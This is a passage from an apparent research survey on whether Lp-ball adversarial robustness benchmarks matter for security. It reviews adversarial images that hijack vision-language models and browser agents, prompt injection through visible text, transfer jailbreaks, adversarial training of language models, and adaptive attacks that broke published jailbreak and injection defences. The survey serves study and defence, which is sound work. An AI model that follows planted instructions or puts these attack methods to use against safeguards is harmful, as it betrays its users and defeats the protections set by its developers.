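Looking for evidence that attackers use gradients can also mislead. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats a statement from earlier work that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network-intrusion detector, but adds no new observations. Even if the statement is true, attackers might still be making small, carefully chosen changes, because they can find these by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection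 System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one at each step. For the Lp benchmark, the size of attackers' changes matters more than how they find them, so the search for near-invisible images by Yuan and colleagues is more informative than the absence of known gradient attacks.

The attacks we observe also depend on the defences in use at the time. Phishers blur logos because blurring works, but a computed attack might also work. If developers train detectors to recognise blurred and cropped logos, some phishers will look for another method, and others will move to a less protected target. We cannot tell from the 2022 logs how many would turn to small computed changes.

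Cost will influence which attacks criminals choose. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part for criminals is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious common mark, not computing an adversarial example. Berlin also asked why a company should prioritize adversarial examples when many more common attacks already get past its detectors.

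AI coding agents have since made that kind of engineering much cheaper. In early 2025, the agents that Carlini and colleagues tested could already break some published defences for a few dollars per attempt. By 2026, an attacker who knew little about machine learning could delegate much of the work to an agent, so the rarity of computed attacks in 2022 is a poor guide to how common they will become.

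An agent that can write an adversarial attack can, however, also produce hundreds of blurred, cropped and reworded phishing pages, so making attacks easier to engineer will not necessarily lead attackers to prefer computed ones. They will have a reason to prefer small computed changes mainly where visible changes stop working or attract unwanted attention. To compute those changes, they will still need a copy of the model, a similar public model or permission to submit enough inputs.

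## Experiments on models that read images and act on them

Language models that accept pictures have given some attackers a reason to alter pictures in ways people won't notice, because the victim is often an honest user who sees the same picture. An altered picture can lead a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text, to repeat an attacker's message to its user. It can also mislead an agent, a system that lets such a model operate a browser or a computer, into buying the wrong product or sending out private files.

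### Why an attacker may want an ordinary-looking picture

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that work from screenshots. In one scenario, an attacker posts a picture on social media. People see nothing odd, but an agent that captures the post on its user's screen follows commands encoded in the picture. If the commands include sharing the post, the attack spreads by itself. The attacker controls only one region of the screen, and they limit the change there with an L∞ budget, as the benchmark does.

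This comes close to the example missing from the taxonomy by Gilmer and colleagues, who in 2018 found no attacker who needed changes too small to detect. But the attacker can start from any attractive picture, and viewers have no original to compare it with, so the attacker doesn't have to keep the change within 8/255. A seller has less freedom when the photograph has to show the product.

The test set attack, which submits unmodified pictures until one causes a mistake, is much weaker against these models. It works on a classifier with ten categories because the classifier will eventually give almost any wrong answer by accident. A model that writes free text is very unlikely to produce a particular web address by accident, so an attacker who wants that output has to compute a change to the picture or write the instruction out in it.

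In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues distinguished two kinds of attacker. A malicious user wants a chatbot to break its developer's rules and doesn't need to hide the attack. A malicious third party plants material that an honest user's assistant will read, and may have to take more care to hide it. Carlini and colleagues attacked three open vision-language models with full access to the weights. In every trial they found an image that made the model produce a toxic phrase of their choice, whereas text-only attacks at the time mostly failed.

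That result showed that training a model to be harmless did not protect it against optimised pictures. It is not evidence that attackers need small changes, because the pictures started as random noise and the attack had no effective limit on how much it could change them. Carlini and colleagues saw "no inherent reason why distortion is important" and reported the size of the changes only to show how easy the attack was.

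### From a misled model to a wrong action

An agent's software picks a command out of the model's answer, matches it to a button or link on the page, and clicks, so the agent does not carry out everything the model writes. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore counted an attack as successful only if the browser performed the attacker's action. By that standard, the strongest earlier attack worked 17.4% of the time.

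Han and colleagues' own attack had an average success rate of 91.9% over 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test site. It makes a bounded change to one picture, such as a product thumbnail, and the change has to work wherever the page places that picture. The attacker prepares the picture with full access to the agent's code and open-weight model, but cannot alter the running agent or the rest of the page. The altered pictures also worked on models that Han and colleagues had not used to make them.

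An attack that influences the model can still fail to change the computer as the attacker intended. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks with a local patch on open computer-using agents. The attacks had a success rate of 84.5% on the easiest of three measures, but only 20.3% of 600 cases ended in the intended change to the computer. A low success rate is weak evidence that an agent is safe, because it may result from a poorly designed attack, as the 17.4% rate did.

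### Whether the pictures work on closed models

Most attackers cannot inspect the weights of a commercial model, but they can try a transfer attack, which means preparing an image on open models and hoping it also works on the commercial one. Whether it does depends heavily on the attacker's goal.

The main negative result concerns jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models. Images made for one model, or for eight at once, always worked on those models but had almost no effect on others, even ones with the same image encoder or language model.

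The pictures carried over only to near-copies of the models they were made on. When two models had the same starting weights and overlapping training data, a picture made on one raised the other's score for harmful help from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original target. Pictures made on eight very similar models did almost as well as a direct attack, but outsiders rarely have eight near-copies of a commercial model. Schaeffer and colleagues stressed that they were not ruling out transfer attacks. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) has since reported jailbreak pictures that carry over, and attributes the earlier failures to pictures that fitted one model too closely.

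Making a closed model misdescribe a picture is much easier. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) altered 100 pictures so that commercial models would describe a different scene. The table gives the success rate at three L∞ budgets.

| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
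| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

Newer models have not closed this gap. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested five recent commercial models in August 2026, using 1,000 image pairs and a budget of 16/255. Their attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, with rates from 55.7% on GPT-5.6-Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 75.6% on Claude Opus 5. On six slightly older commercial models it averaged 75.0%. Two earlier attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on those six, so testing with only those two would have made the models look nearly immune.

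Simple ways of cleaning up the images helped only partly. In a smaller test on the six older models, JPEG compression lowered the attack's success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and the best of six methods lowered it to 58.7%. An attacker who expected the clean-up might succeed more often.

These are serious failures of perception, but success meant only that another model rated the description similar enough to the attacker's chosen scene. No closed model in these tests gave dangerous help or controlled a browser. A wrong description might still be enough for an attacker if an agent chooses products by their pictures. The budget of 16/255 is twice the usual one for CIFAR-10 and four times the usual one for ImageNet, so a high score at the standard budgets would not cover these attacks.

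### Putting a robust encoder into an existing model

Many vision-language models process images with a separate encoder, a network that turns a picture into numbers for the language model to use. CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with text, is a common choice. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained this encoder adversarially and put it back into two existing models, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, without retraining anything else.

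Let φ₀ be the original encoder and φ the new one. For each training picture x, the method minimises

loss = the largest value of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖₂² for any z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The new encoder should produce nearly the same numbers for an attacked picture as the original encoder did for the clean one. Clean pictures also keep nearly the same numbers, so the language model can use the new encoder as it is. The training needs no labels and took about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues trained one version at 2/255 and another at 4/255.

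The table shows LLaVA's results with the original encoder and with the 4/255 version. CIDEr measures how well a caption matches human-written ones, and scores can exceed 100.

| Task | Original, no attack | Original, attacked at 4/255 | Robust, no attack | Robust, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 115.5 | 3.1 | 102.4 | 40.9 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 77.5 | 1.0 | 61.6 | 22.8 |
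| VQAv2, questions about pictures | 74.5% | 0.0% | 68.3% | 30.5% |
| TextVQA, questions about text in pictures | 37.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% | 10.9% |

Under attack, the model does much better with the robust encoder than with the non-robust one, which fails almost completely, but it still answers fewer than half as many questions correctly as it does when it isn't attacked. On ordinary pictures, the robust encoder lowered accuracy on general questions by about six percentage points. Accuracy on questions about text, which an agent working from screenshots needs to read, fell by about a quarter of its original value. The model also made more mistakes about which objects a picture contained. The 2/255 version of the encoder was more accurate on ordinary pictures, with 71.7% on VQAv2 and 31.9% on TextVQA, but resisted the attacks less well.

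Protection was much better against an attacker who needs exact words. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA repeat six messages, including a link to a website and a command to send an email, using 25 pictures for each. At 4/255, the original model repeated the message in all 150 trials, the model with the 2/255 encoder in three, and the model with the 4/255 encoder in none. An attack with far fewer steps was much less successful on the original model, so a test that used only that attack would have missed most of the danger. No failures in 150 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of around 2%, which would matter to an attacker who can post thousands of pictures.

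Robust accuracy understates a model's protection against an attacker trying to send users to the attacker's own website. It counts every wrong caption as a failure, but only a few of the possible wrong captions would send a user there.

The robust encoder also reduced jailbreaks at budgets well beyond those used in its training. With its original encoder, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 harmful requests without an attack, 24 under an attack at 16/255 and 36 at 64/255. With the robust encoder, the counts were 13, 15 and 23. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary because a better attack might succeed more often.

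Used as a plain classifier, the same encoder scored 77.7% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 34.6% under attack at 4/255. The network that leads RobustBench scores 73.71% at twice that budget, but it can only classify images into ten categories and was trained on pictures made for that task. The best leaderboard score is therefore a poor guide to the robustness of the encoder inside a general assistant.

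### Stronger attacks and larger encoders

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) repeated the comparison on LLaVA with a budget of 8/255 and a stronger sequence of attacks. They retrained the encoder from *Robust CLIP* to accept larger images. The table shows averages over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets.

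| Image encoder | Captions, no attack (CIDEr) | Captions, attacked | Questions, no attack | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| *Robust CLIP*, trained at 4/255 | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Robust ImageNet classifier | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| Encoder trained adversarially on web pictures and text | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Same encoder, with the rest of the model also trained adversarially | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

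At this budget, attackers could again usually make the model with the *Robust CLIP* encoder produce the caption they wanted, partly because the budget was twice the one used in training. Malik and colleagues also blame the requirement that the new encoder imitate the old one. They avoided this requirement by training the language model to work with the new encoder.

The row for the ImageNet classifier is the most direct test of whether leaderboard robustness carries over. This network was trained with the kind of L∞ training that scores well on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard, yet it nearly halved the quality of ordinary captions and resisted attacks less well than the *Robust CLIP* encoder. It was also smaller, which may explain part of the difference. The encoder that did best used the same kind of adversarial training on a huge collection of pictures with text. The training method therefore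 carried over to vision-language models much better than the classifier did, as one would expect on the testbed reading.

Adversarial training of the whole model worked only with a robust encoder. When Malik and colleagues started from ordinary CLIP, the caption score without an attack fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under attack was zero. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) instead uses written descriptions to guide the adversarial training of CLIP.

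A larger version of the encoder trained on web pictures and text also reduced the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. With it, LLaVA correctly answered 42.3% of questions about text in pictures, compared with 42.9% with ordinary CLIP. Under attack, it answered only 17.8% correctly. Malik and colleagues also found that adding random noise to each picture protected an otherwise undefended model surprisingly well, even when the attacker allowed for noise, but not against an attacker who knew everything about the defence.

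Both studies of encoders used LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and neither tested its encoder in an agent. The evidence from agents is less encouraging. Three existing defences had little effect on the attack by Han and colleagues, and defences designed against it worked only when they made the agent much worse at its normal tasks.

### Text and patches outside the budget

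An attacker can also add text to the picture. Black letters on a white background lie far outside the 8/255 budget, so robustness inside the ball does not guarantee robustness to them. CLIP may classify an object with a handwritten label as the thing named on the label. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which tests this weakness in household robots, cites a benchmark in which text in the picture lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

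Written instructions can also redirect agents. *VPI-Bench* (2025) placed visible instructions on web pages and in messages. Agents that controlled a browser nearly always tried to follow them on real or imitation pages of Amazon, Booking and the BBC. Among agents that controlled a whole computer, one running Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the attacker's task in 31.67% of the Amazon trials, compared with 4.44% for one running the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are outdated, but the difference shows that a newer model is not always safer.

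*MIRAGE* (2026) put instructions into the kind of content that ordinary users post in phone apps, and all five agents it tested were vulnerable. How realistic an example looked did not predict whether it worked. An attacker who wants to avoid attention can therefore write something that resembles a normal review or message, even though adding that text changes the image far more than any pixel budget allows.

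Defences against text are different too. *Dyslexify* (2025) switches off the parts of CLIP that pass on written words. This improved accuracy on pictures with misleading written labels by up to 22.06% and lowered it on ordinary ones by less than 1%. The method suits a system that classifies skin lesions, but not an agent that has to read buttons and prices. Attackers can also use conspicuous patches, and L∞ training protected classifiers poorly against these in experiments by Wu and colleagues.

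### Where an Lp score measures security directly

An Lp score measures security directly when the attacker can set pixel values, has the encoder or a close copy, and would lose something if people noticed the change. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the image encoder, so keeping the language model secret may give little protection if the image encoder is public.

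| Deployment | What an Lp score measures |
|---|---|
| Assistant with a public encoder, reading strangers' pictures that its user also sees | A real attack directly, if evaluators test the assistant itself on its own tasks |
| Closed model reading the same pictures | The worst case within the budget; transfer attacks are weaker but may use 16/255 |
| Agent browsing with nobody watching | One route among several, since visible text can also work |
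| Chatbot whose own user is the attacker | Little, because this attacker can submit any picture |
| Robot that sees through a camera | Little, because an attacker can rarely set individual pixel values |

In the first row, the score can even understate robustness. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) points out that an attacker who may change the whole image can do everything that an attacker limited to one region can, at the same budget. The paper describes whole-image noise as realistic for digital agents and less feasible for robots.

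The share of the attack surface that a score covers depends on the attacker's alternatives. Let a be the success rate of small changes, b that of visible text or patches, and d the chance that somebody notices a visible attack and stops it. An attacker who picks the better option succeeds at a rate of

max(a, b × (1 − d)).

Suppose attacks inside the Lp ball succeed 90% of the time, and attacks using visible text succeed 30% of the time when nobody is watching. A perfect defence inside the ball then lowers the attacker's success from 90% to 30%, or to 6% if people stop 80% of visible attacks. If nobody is watching and visible text already works 90% of the time, the defence changes nothing. The benchmark score doesn't cover instructions hidden in a page's code, because they never pass through the image encoder.

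## Whether the work has helped to defend language models and other capable systems

Research on Lp balls has given language-model developers a useful training method and a sound rule for testing defences, but it has not produced a language model that withstands determined attackers. This record is evidence about the testbed reading, the view that the benchmark is valuable for what researchers learn from it.

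### The case for a simple test problem

In a 2018 lecture, Goodfellow called norm balls "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning". Biologists study fruit flies because they are cheap and breed quickly, and much of what they learn applies to other animals. He thought norm balls suited basic research because they posed a clear and difficult problem, but added that they were irrelevant for most practical purposes.

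Goodfellow wanted to know how classifiers perform on every possible input, but a computer can supply correct labels only for pictures close to one that is already labelled. On this account, the budget should be as large as the labels allow, regardless of what people notice, and Goodfellow called it a common misconception that researchers want the changes to be imperceptible. An undated blog post, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, suggests, less flatteringly, that the ball is popular because the problem fits in one short equation and requires no knowledge of any application.

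In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues treat robustness as a measure of progress towards human abilities. On many tasks, machines roughly match people on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can push the machines' accuracy far below that of the least informed person. They also ask researchers to state a threat model even when security is not the aim, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. Researchers can make the claim testable by limiting the attacker's changes to an Lp ball.

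*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most forceful version of the testbed argument for capable AI systems. It points out that even robustness to small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade, and argues that if researchers cannot make progress on carefully scoped, formal problems, there is little hope for the vaguer problems of language-model security. Carlini, one of the paper's four authors, said more bluntly in a 2024 talk, "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". "Nowhere" is an exaggeration, since the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from at most 45.8% in 2017 to about 74%.

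The argument is strongest when the harder problem includes the easier one, as when an attacker can upload altered pictures to an assistant. Attacks on text do not involve altering pixels, so for them the argument is only an analogy. If researchers could not solve a problem with exact rules and automatic scoring in ten years, they probably won't solve one with vague rules and unreliable scoring either. But the analogy is incomplete, because the operator of a language model has options that a classifier on RobustBench lacks, such as having the model refuse to answer.

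### How language models differ from image classifiers

Most of the features that made the Lp ball convenient have no equivalent in language.

| | Image classifier on an Lp benchmark | Language model under attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may submit | A given picture, changed within a budget | Usually any text at all |
| What counts as failure | A wrong label | An answer that somebody judges harmful |
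| How an attack searches | In small steps along a gradient | By choosing whole words or pieces of words |
| Why the starting input matters | It determines the correct answer | It usually doesn't, because the answer is harmful whatever the prompt |

The last row shows why nobody has agreed on a perturbation budget for language models. Replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier, so researchers need a limit on changes that ensures the picture still shows a cat. Instructions for making explosives are harmful whatever prompt produced them, so there is no original prompt to center an Lp ball on.

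Judging whether an attack has succeeded is also difficult. Evaluators usually ask another language model whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues note that many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it contains nothing dangerous. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) adds that some benchmarks combine different kinds of harm in one score. For instance, a model may lose points for reproducing copyrighted text even though its developer never trained it to refuse such requests.

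One of the best checks on image defences also fails for language models. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always defeat the classifier, so an attack that fails under those conditions must be faulty. Attacks on language models already have no limit on how much they change the input, yet automatic ones often fail even against undefended models. An evaluator who sees an attack fail therefore has no equally simple way to tell whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak.

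Rando and colleagues also note that some researchers disagree with them and think the problems look harder only because the field has moved from toy problems to real security. Researchers could have invented toy problems for language models, such as attacks limited to a fixed-length prefix, but mostly chose not to. This is a reasonable defence of the choice of problem, though it doesn't make progress easier to measure.

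Others think jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than misclassifications, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, whereas a classifier has to recognise guacamole and also never call a cat guacamole. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. In the image experiments, a robust encoder protected a model much better against attacks meant to produce an exact message than against attacks meant to produce a wrong caption. This gives the optimistic view some support, though harmful help can take far more forms than one exact message.

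On a more practical view, a weak model may be acceptable if the defences around it make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers have protected users, but they object that outsiders cannot properly test a system that is secret and keeps changing. Schwinn and colleagues point out that language has an advantage here because filters can examine the meaning of a request and of the answer, whereas an image classifier outputs only a single label, which gives a filter almost nothing to examine.

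Many people also believe that developers are already making progress, since newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be generally true but distinguish it from worst-case security, because most models still produce harmful answers under attack. Making failures rarer is valuable when each one does limited damage, but much less so when a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

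### Adversarial training inside a language model

Adversarial training is the clearest case of a method that carried over. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Tokens change in jumps, but embeddings vary continuously, so an attack can follow gradients through them as it does through pixels. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, therefore put an L2 ball around each embedding. For a prompt x, the attack may add a change δᵢ to the embedding of token i as long as

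‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε.

The attack takes ten steps, each of which makes a chosen harmful answer more likely. If ŷ is that answer and y is a refusal, training reduces

loss = log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y | x + δ),

where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer. One version adds a term that keeps the model useful on ordinary requests. Apart from the target answers, this is the procedure that Mądry and colleagues defined for images.

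Working with embeddings saved a great deal of computation. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on attacks made of real tokens, needed at least 299 times as much. R2D2 took 1,568 seconds per batch of training data, compared with 3.2 seconds for the new method.

Nobody can type an altered embedding, so these training attacks are as unrealistic as the feature-space attacks on malware detectors. Training on them nevertheless made models more robust to attacks that use real text. After this training, one small model, Phi-3-Mini, resisted every attack in the main tests, which used 40 harmful requests. Fine-tuning another model in the same way but without the attacks did not make it more robust, so the attacks caused the gain. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between losses under embedding attacks and under one text attack, although their p-value implies that they compared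 only about four models.

They themselves found that the trained models tended to refuse commands, including harmless ones, but to answer the same requests when worded politely. Nearly all the training requests were commands, so the models had partly learned to recognise a style of writing.

Later tests found larger gaps. *MixAT* (2025) compares several kinds of training on the model Zephyr-7B, using 40 harmful requests. In the PAIR attack, another language model keeps rewording the request, while GCG adds a string of tokens found using gradients. The fourth column counts a request as broken if at least one of seven tests succeeded, which is closest to what an attacker who can try them all would face.

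| Training | PAIR | GCG | At least one test | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Reworded requests only | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 97.5% |
| L2 ball around the original request (Xhonneux and colleagues) | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 97.5% |
| L2 ball around reworded requests (MixAT) | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 97.5% |

Xhonneux and colleagues had reported a 10% success rate for PAIR on their version of Zephyr, against 42.5% here. *MixAT* applied the method to a newer model, Llama3-8B, and at least one attack still succeeded on 82.5% of requests, compared with 90% for the undefended model.

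The table also shows that the ball helps when combined with rewording. Neither gave much protection alone, but putting a ball around each reworded request left only 15% of requests broken. That is a good result for a method taken from image research, but it is still one request in seven, on a small model, against attacks not designed to defeat this defence.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain why training against attacks inside a ball is not enough. Adversarial training makes a model safe near the prompts in its training data, but a request in the past tense or in another language may be far from all of them, and even a perfect search inside every ball would not fix this. Hu and colleagues generated 1,600 more varied prompts with a second language model before applying the embedding attacks, and report much better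 robustness than earlier methods. They kept the training loop from image research but dropped its fixed budget, setting the radius of the ball to infinity and limiting the attack only by its number of steps.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) applied an Lp limit to changes in a hidden layer, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. The researchers hoped that these changes could trigger failures that developers would struggle to find by searching through inputs, though they did not expect anyone to attack a hidden layer.

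Casper and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on hidden-layer attacks and tested it against 18 of the unforeseen attacks collected by Kaufmann and colleagues. This training produced all of the best combinations of clean accuracy and robustness. Most versions trained on ordinary Lp attacks became less robust to the 18 attacks. This differs from the average gains that Kaufmann and colleagues found, possibly because Casper and colleagues only fine-tuned an existing network for one pass through the data. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries in text, training on hidden-layer attacks did only about 1% better than training on embedding attacks.

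In the *MixAT* comparison, a later hidden-layer method did poorly on Zephyr. At least one test attack succeeded on 97.5% of requests against one version and 52.5% against another, and the second version answered only 45% of harmless requests. Work on embedding attacks continues with *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), which gives more weight in training to the examples that are hardest for the model.

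### More computation when the model answers

Giving a model more computation for reasoning can also make it more robust, and this method owes little to Lp research. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested it on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, early models that reason in writing before they answer. They did not adversarially train the models against the attacks. In many of the tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the models were given more computation.

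In one test, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to change its answer. In another, it looked up facts on a website that contained planted instructions. One attack optimised embeddings within a norm limit, much as Xhonneux and colleagues did in training, and more reasoning helped against this attack too. Adversarial training usually makes a model worse at ordinary tasks, whereas extra reasoning generally makes it better.

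The improvement depended on clear rules. When the attacker wanted help with misuse, extra reasoning often failed to lower the attack's success rate, because the attacker found wordings for which an answer did not clearly break the policy. Zaremba and colleagues write that a safe model has to separate instructions from data, have a policy to follow, know that policy, and apply it to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments show that extra computation helps a model apply the policy, but they do not address the other three requirements.

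Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but more computation made the models less robust when their reasoning steps were accessible. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation improves robustness most in models that are already robust, for example through adversarial training. If that holds for larger systems, Lp research could help by preparing models to benefit from reasoning, even where adversarial training alone gives weak protection.

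### A superhuman Go program

The board game Go is another simple test of worst-case reliability. A program either wins or loses, and the rules limit what its opponent can do, instead of a pixel budget. The best programs play far better than any person, but in 2023 researchers used a "cyclic attack" to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97% of games. The attack makes KataGo lose a large ring of stones. Amateurs can learn to defend against it, and the attacking program plays so badly that they beat it.

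*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added positions from the cyclic attack to the program's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a new program on a vision transformer, in case the older network design was the source of the weakness. They then trained new attackers, which could query each defended program's network but not see its weights.

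| Defended program | New attacker | Search steps per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, a new kind | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
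| After nine rounds | Same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. After nine rounds, the program lost only a few percent of its games against the earlier attackers, and more search made it much harder for some new attackers to win. But training the gift attacker took 6% of the computation that went into the program it beat, and the separately trained attacker in the table took less than 5%. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and people found these variations no harder to defend against than the original.

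This resembles the results for image classifiers, where training on one kind of attack protected well against that kind and less well against others. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, but finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much computation as the defence in the nine rounds. They conclude that if researchers cannot make a superhuman program robust in a game with fixed rules, making open-ended applications robust will probably be harder still.

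The experiment is good evidence that greater ability does not by itself make a system reliable in the worst case, but weaker evidence about whether a whole deployed system can be secure. KataGo must answer every move and faces the same attacker repeatedly, while a company that runs an AI assistant can let it refuse requests, require a person to approve actions, or close the attacker's account.

### Testing defences with adaptive attacks

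Researchers working on image classifiers took years to learn that a defence has to be tested against attacks designed to beat it, and the lesson applies almost unchanged to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material a model reads for its user. The developers of most of these defences had reported near-zero attack success rates. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

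| Kind of defence | Examples | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

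Fixed lists of old attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against the defences in the first row and 2% against MetaSecAlign. As the two figures for MELON show, keeping the design secret reduced the attacker's success somewhat, but most attacks still worked, which illustrates Kerckhoffs' principle. Nasr and colleagues consider current testing of language-model defences worse than testing in the image field was a decade earlier. They still see a use for detectors, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

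They also draw a lesson from vision, where training on a fixed collection of attacks never gave lasting robustness. Only training that kept searching for new worst cases did, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. Several of the broken language defences had repeated the mistake of training on a fixed collection.

The tools of image research transferred less well than the rule. For images, short programs such as PGD could find better attacks than any person could. For text, gradient attacks remain unreliable, and people still do better. On a selected set of defences, an automatic search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the more than 500 entrants in a contest together succeeded in all of them. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) similarly reports that people holding longer conversations did better than six automatic attacks against each of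 four defences. Nasr and colleagues therefore think that testing language models is more like ordinary computer security, where experts study one system at a time, than like research on adversarial images.

AI agents may be improving the attacks used to test language models. In *Claudini* by Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, a coding agent started from existing attack programs and repeatedly improved them. Against a model built as a safeguard, its attacks succeeded up to 40% of the time on requests about weapons of mass destruction, compared with at most 10% for existing methods. Against a large version of MetaSecAlign, they succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 56% for the best existing method. The attacks need access to the model's weights, so they are more useful to evaluators than to most outsiders. If such agents keep improving, language-model research could get something like AutoAttack,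 and robustness scores measured with older attacks would then look too high.

Many published image defences had been broken by outsiders, but in early 2025 Schwinn and colleagues predicted that outsiders would seldom break language-model defences in such numbers, because the attacks take too much time and computation. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 language-model defences within the year, although their team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who have more resources than most academics.

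Schwinn and colleagues mainly propose that researchers test language models on a few problems defined as clearly as the Lp ball. One is whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect far more reliably than harmfulness in general. In another, developers train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. Evaluators then know that a successful attack exists, so if their search fails, they know the search method missed it. This would restore part of the check that image researchers get by allowing perturbations of unlimited size.

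Schwinn and colleagues also give arguments against their proposal. Real attackers face filters and monitoring as well as a model, and a simplified test may leave out the weaknesses that matter. People studying working systems discovered that rewording a request in the past tense could defeat many models, a weakness that automatic attacks had missed. Models also change so quickly that a solution to a small problem may soon be obsolete. These are good reasons to keep testing whole systems, and Schwinn and colleagues want to do so alongside the simpler tests.

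### Four ways the leaderboard could saturate

A nearly perfect Lp score would mean different things for capable AI depending on how developers reached it. No leaderboard has a score close to that, so the table gives expectations based on the evidence so far, assuming that other tests accompany the score.

| Source of the high score | Score under a new adaptive attack | Protection against warps, stickers and patches |
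|---|---|---|
| More data and computation | Stays high | Better on average, with weak points remaining |
| Fitting to the standard attacks | Falls sharply | Little or no better |
| A general new principle | Stays high | Much better, without training on them |
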